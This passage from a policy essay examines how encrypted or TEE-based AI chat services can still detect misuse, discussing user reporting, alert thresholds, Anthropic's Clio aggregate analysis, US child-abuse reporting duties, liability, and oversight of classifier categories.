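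Christakis and Swire note that people at Meta can review an Incognito Chat only if the user reports it. Someone who asks for malware and receives it has no reason to report the chat, and no other person is in it who could. User reports can still reveal dangerous medical advice or a model that encourages self-harm, because the user may be the victim. The provider could program the model to report users, but the provider would then be deciding what to report, as it does with a safety classifier.

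### Thresholds and aggregate statistics

A provider could also keep flagged text encrypted until an account has produced several alerts, as Apple planned to do with photos.

Suppose each of 10 million people has 1,000 harmless sessions a year, and the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of them. The average person then causes one false alert a year. If the errors are independent, a threshold of five alerts would expose about 37,000 innocent people a year, and a threshold of ten would expose about one. In practice the errors would cluster on people like the engineer, who might reach ten alerts within weeks. A high threshold would also miss an attacker who needs only one answer.

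Another threshold system in Scheffler and Mayer's survey reveals a message once enough different people have reported it. It is meant for false rumours that spread widely, and works because many people receive the same message. Conversations with a model are mostly private and different from each other, so several people usually won't have the same message to report.

Aggregate statistics can help a provider learn about misuse without opening individual conversations. Anthropic described a system for this, Clio, in December 2024. A Claude model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details. Software groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. Clio discards groups that involve too few people, and analysts read the descriptions of the rest.

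Anthropic reported that it had used Clio to find a network of accounts producing spam for search engines. It also found that its classifiers were wrongly flagging some programming questions about security, which could affect the hospital's engineer. Clio needs plaintext, but a provider could run the same steps inside a TEE, much as Google does to count topics in transcripts from its Recorder app.

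The minimum group size protects individuals but hides an attacker who works alone. Anthropic lets authorised staff trace a group back to accounts for safety investigations, which would be impossible in a system that keeps requests unlinkable.

Scheffler and Mayer recommend private statistics of this type so that the public can check claims about a moderation system, such as its false-positive rate. Counting alerts is easy, but measuring the false-positive rate also requires knowing which alerts were wrong. A provider could estimate the rate from conversations that users volunteer, or by running the classifier on harmless test conversations. Both estimates would be rough, because volunteers may differ from other users and test conversations may differ from real ones.

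### The duty to report child abuse images

US law (18 U.S.C. § 2258A) requires online providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material once they have actual knowledge of it. Reports go to the CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs. The section does not require providers to monitor their users or search for such material.

OpenAI cites this reporting duty as its reason for keeping suspect images even under zero data retention (ZDR). The duty requires OpenAI to report abuse images it finds, but scanning for them is the company's own choice.

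It is unclear what "actual knowledge" means if a classifier inside a TEE flags an image that nobody at the company can see. An alert such as "child abuse, severe" gives the provider a reason for concern but no image to examine or report. OpenAI's exception avoids this problem by letting staff see the image. To keep the exception in a service that runs inside a TEE, OpenAI would need a way to send flagged images out of the TEE. Its promise that staff cannot read content would then not cover a parent's bath-time photo that the classifier mistook for abuse. Meta mostly avoids this conflict because Incognito Chat accepts only text.

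A more accurate classifier would expose fewer innocent pictures to reviewers. OpenAI has built one that looks for visual signs of abuse, so it can flag new and AI-generated images that are not on any list. It gives each image a risk score to help reviewers prioritize. In OpenAI's early internal tests, Business Standard reports, the classifier cut the number of images needing review by 48% while finding roughly as many abusive ones as the existing system. The company also said that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse, which follows from finding a similar number of abusive images among about half as many flagged ones.

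### Liability without knowledge

Christakis and Swire argue that a provider unable to read conversations may avoid some legal responsibility for them, an effect they call "no knowledge, no liability". Many claims against chatbot companies depend on what the company knew or should have known. These include wrongful-death suits filed against OpenAI in April 2026 over an attack in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge, and earlier suits over the suicides of minors.

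The law can therefore discourage monitoring, because a provider that watches more closely for danger creates more evidence in its records that it knew about a danger and failed to act. A provider that processes chats in a TEE and keeps nothing has no such records. Christakis and Swire also expect such a provider to refer fewer users to the police, because it will less often know enough to do so.

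"No knowledge, no liability" is too strong as a general rule, and Christakis and Swire qualify it. Plaintiffs can still argue that the provider should have known enough to reduce the harm. Courts and regulators would then have to examine decisions the provider made in advance, such as what its classifiers flag and what its model refuses. A provider that receives 12 "violence, severe" alerts about one account can hardly claim to have known nothing, although it may not know enough to warn anyone.

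The police will probably object that unreadable chats hide evidence, as they have long said of encrypted messaging. Christakis and Swire consider whether the dispute over chatbots is a new one. Unlike a messaging company, which carries other people's words, a chatbot provider runs one end of the conversation, so encryption can leave it unable to inspect what its own product wrote. But in both disputes a company chooses to make content unreadable, and the question is whether the benefit to investigators justifies the harm to everyone else's privacy and security.

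Swire and other colleagues have argued that police still have plenty of other evidence, including location records, data from devices and cloud backups. This argument is convincing when police already have a suspect, but less so when a conversation with a model is the first sign that someone is planning violence, because nobody yet has a reason to look at that person's phone.

### Who can add categories

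At present the provider generally decides what its classifiers look for. Christakis and Swire note, for example, that Meta sets the threshold at which its protected classifiers refuse a request, although it cannot see the refusals. A provider might add categories on its own initiative or at a government's demand. Scheffler and Mayer warn that a small code change can turn a system that reports only to the user into one that reports to the company.

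Limiting the size of the signal would do little to prevent this. Increasing the number of categories from 16 to 32 adds only about one bit per verdict, and widening the definition of "extremism" to include peaceful protest adds none.

New categories also add false alarms. If each of 16 categories wrongly flags a different 0.1% of harmless sessions, together they flag 1.6%, which raises the number of false alerts in the earlier example from 100,000 to 1.6 million. A provider that published a limit on its total rate of alerts would have some reason to keep the list short, but a category aimed at a few dissidents would easily fit within the limit.

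Researchers have given users few ways to check what a classifier covers. In 82 of the works that Scheffler and Mayer studied, the user has to trust a promise or hidden information on the server. About half mention a need for transparency, but only four propose a concrete way to provide it. In all but one of the works that use TEEs and mention attestation, only the server can verify the attestation.

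Two papers that appeared after the survey's literature search offer better tools for checking lists of forbidden images. Bartusek and colleagues let users verify a rule about a secret list, such as a limit on its length. Scheffler and colleagues propose a design in which several child-safety groups must sign the list and the server can prove that a particular picture is not on it. Their design also ensures that users eventually learn if the system has revealed their content, even if the match was correct.

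Some of these ideas would also work for text classifiers. No practical proof can show that a large classifier ignores every conversation about protest, but a public program around the classifier can enforce a published list of categories. Each addition to that list could require signatures from outside organisations, while the provider could still update how it detects an existing category the same day. The provider could broaden an existing category instead of adding one, so outsiders would also need to test the classifier regularly with harmless conversations on sensitive subjects.

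Business customers can notice a new category more easily than individuals can. In OpenAI's system for customer-controlled storage, the customer receives the full alert and can compare it with the published list of categories. Someone with a personal account may never hear about an alert unless the provider has to disclose it. Delayed notices would help, but a government might order the provider to keep both the new category and the alerts secret. A transparency log could still show outsiders that the classifier had changed, but not how.
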